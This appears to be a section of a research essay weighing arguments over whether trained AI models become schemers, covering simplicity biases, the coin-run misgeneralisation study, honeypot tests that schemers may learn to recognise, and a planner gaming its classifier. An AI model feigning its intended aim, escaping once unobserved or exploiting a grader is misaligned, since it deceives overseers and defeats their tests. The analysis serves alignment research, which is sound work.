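### What the results on sampling and simplicity add

Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' work as evidence that training mostly finds what the prior over weights favours. This evidence conflicts with Peleg and Hein's results. A more basic problem is that Mingard and colleagues compared functions only on test images of the same kind as the training images. A schemer and a system with the intended aim would agree on inputs of the same kind as their training data, so this method would count them as the same function. Even if SGD and random sampling agreed perfectly, we would not know how the volume is divided between schemers and systems with the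 intended aim.

Counting by volume may favour schemers in one respect. If training performance does not depend on what a schemer ultimately values, the weights that store this aim can vary without raising the loss, which lowers the RLCT. Hubinger similarly says that, apart from regularisation, gradient descent would no longer push the aim to change. But Carlsmith sees a problem for the usual argument that a schemer behaves well to protect its aim from change. If the aim drifts anyway, or if a preference for simplicity keeps changing it, good behaviour doesn't protect it and the motive for scheming is weaker.

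Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. Parity shows that this can be a poor guide to what networks learn. Belrose and Pope appeal instead to two biases of actual networks, and argue that both count against scheming:

- Networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.
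- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because a rare exception barely affects average sensitivity. A function that outputs 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1 has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, compared with 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that copies one bit. The second point applies less to models that write out their reasoning. Hahn and Rofin found that intermediate results removed most of the difficulty of parity for transformers, and such results could presumably also help with chains of if-then reasoning.

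### Which rule does a trained system follow?

Experiments can test which rule a system learns when the possible rules eventually lead to different behaviour. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recounts a 2023 study by Langosco and co-workers, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this.

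The first result confirms that a system can adopt an unintended rule when the training data fit that rule and the intended one equally well. The second is evidence against the strict counting argument, because the agent learned the intended rule even though many strange rules would also have fitted the few episodes with a moved coin.

Marty and colleagues predicted when networks would switch between rules, but their method is hard to extend to scheming because it needs training data in which only one rule is informative. Such data would have to reward a schemer's aim but not the intended one, or the reverse. By assumption, the two aims lead to the same behaviour in training, so no such data exist within the situations that training covers. Developers could instead create situations in which a schemer would think it could safely stop pretending. Hubinger expects this to expose some early schemers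 but to stop working as systems get better at recognising the tests. He also warns that training a system on the cases caught this way may only make it more cautious.

### Does a trained model have a separate aim?

The formula for the odds assumes that a model has an aim that can be specified separately from the rest of its workings. Belrose and Pope reject this assumption. In their view, a model learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and a goal is a label that people put on the resulting pattern of behaviour.

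They give the example of a hospital planning system that samples N possible plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system contains an explicit objective, but increasing N would make it find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating, rather than make it scheme to avoid lawsuits.

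The example shows that an objective inside a system need not describe what the whole system does. It is less convincing as a model of a system that makes its own long-term plans and understands how people will respond to them. Hubinger calls his three-part model a simplification and expects real systems to be messier. Carlsmith doubts that a model's goals can be cleanly separated from its other abilities.

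If aims are not separate, k and s have no clear meaning, and the simplicity argument cannot be stated in this form. The underlying problem remains, because habits learned in training also do not settle what a model will do in new situations. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which of a model's learned patterns will prevail in those situations.
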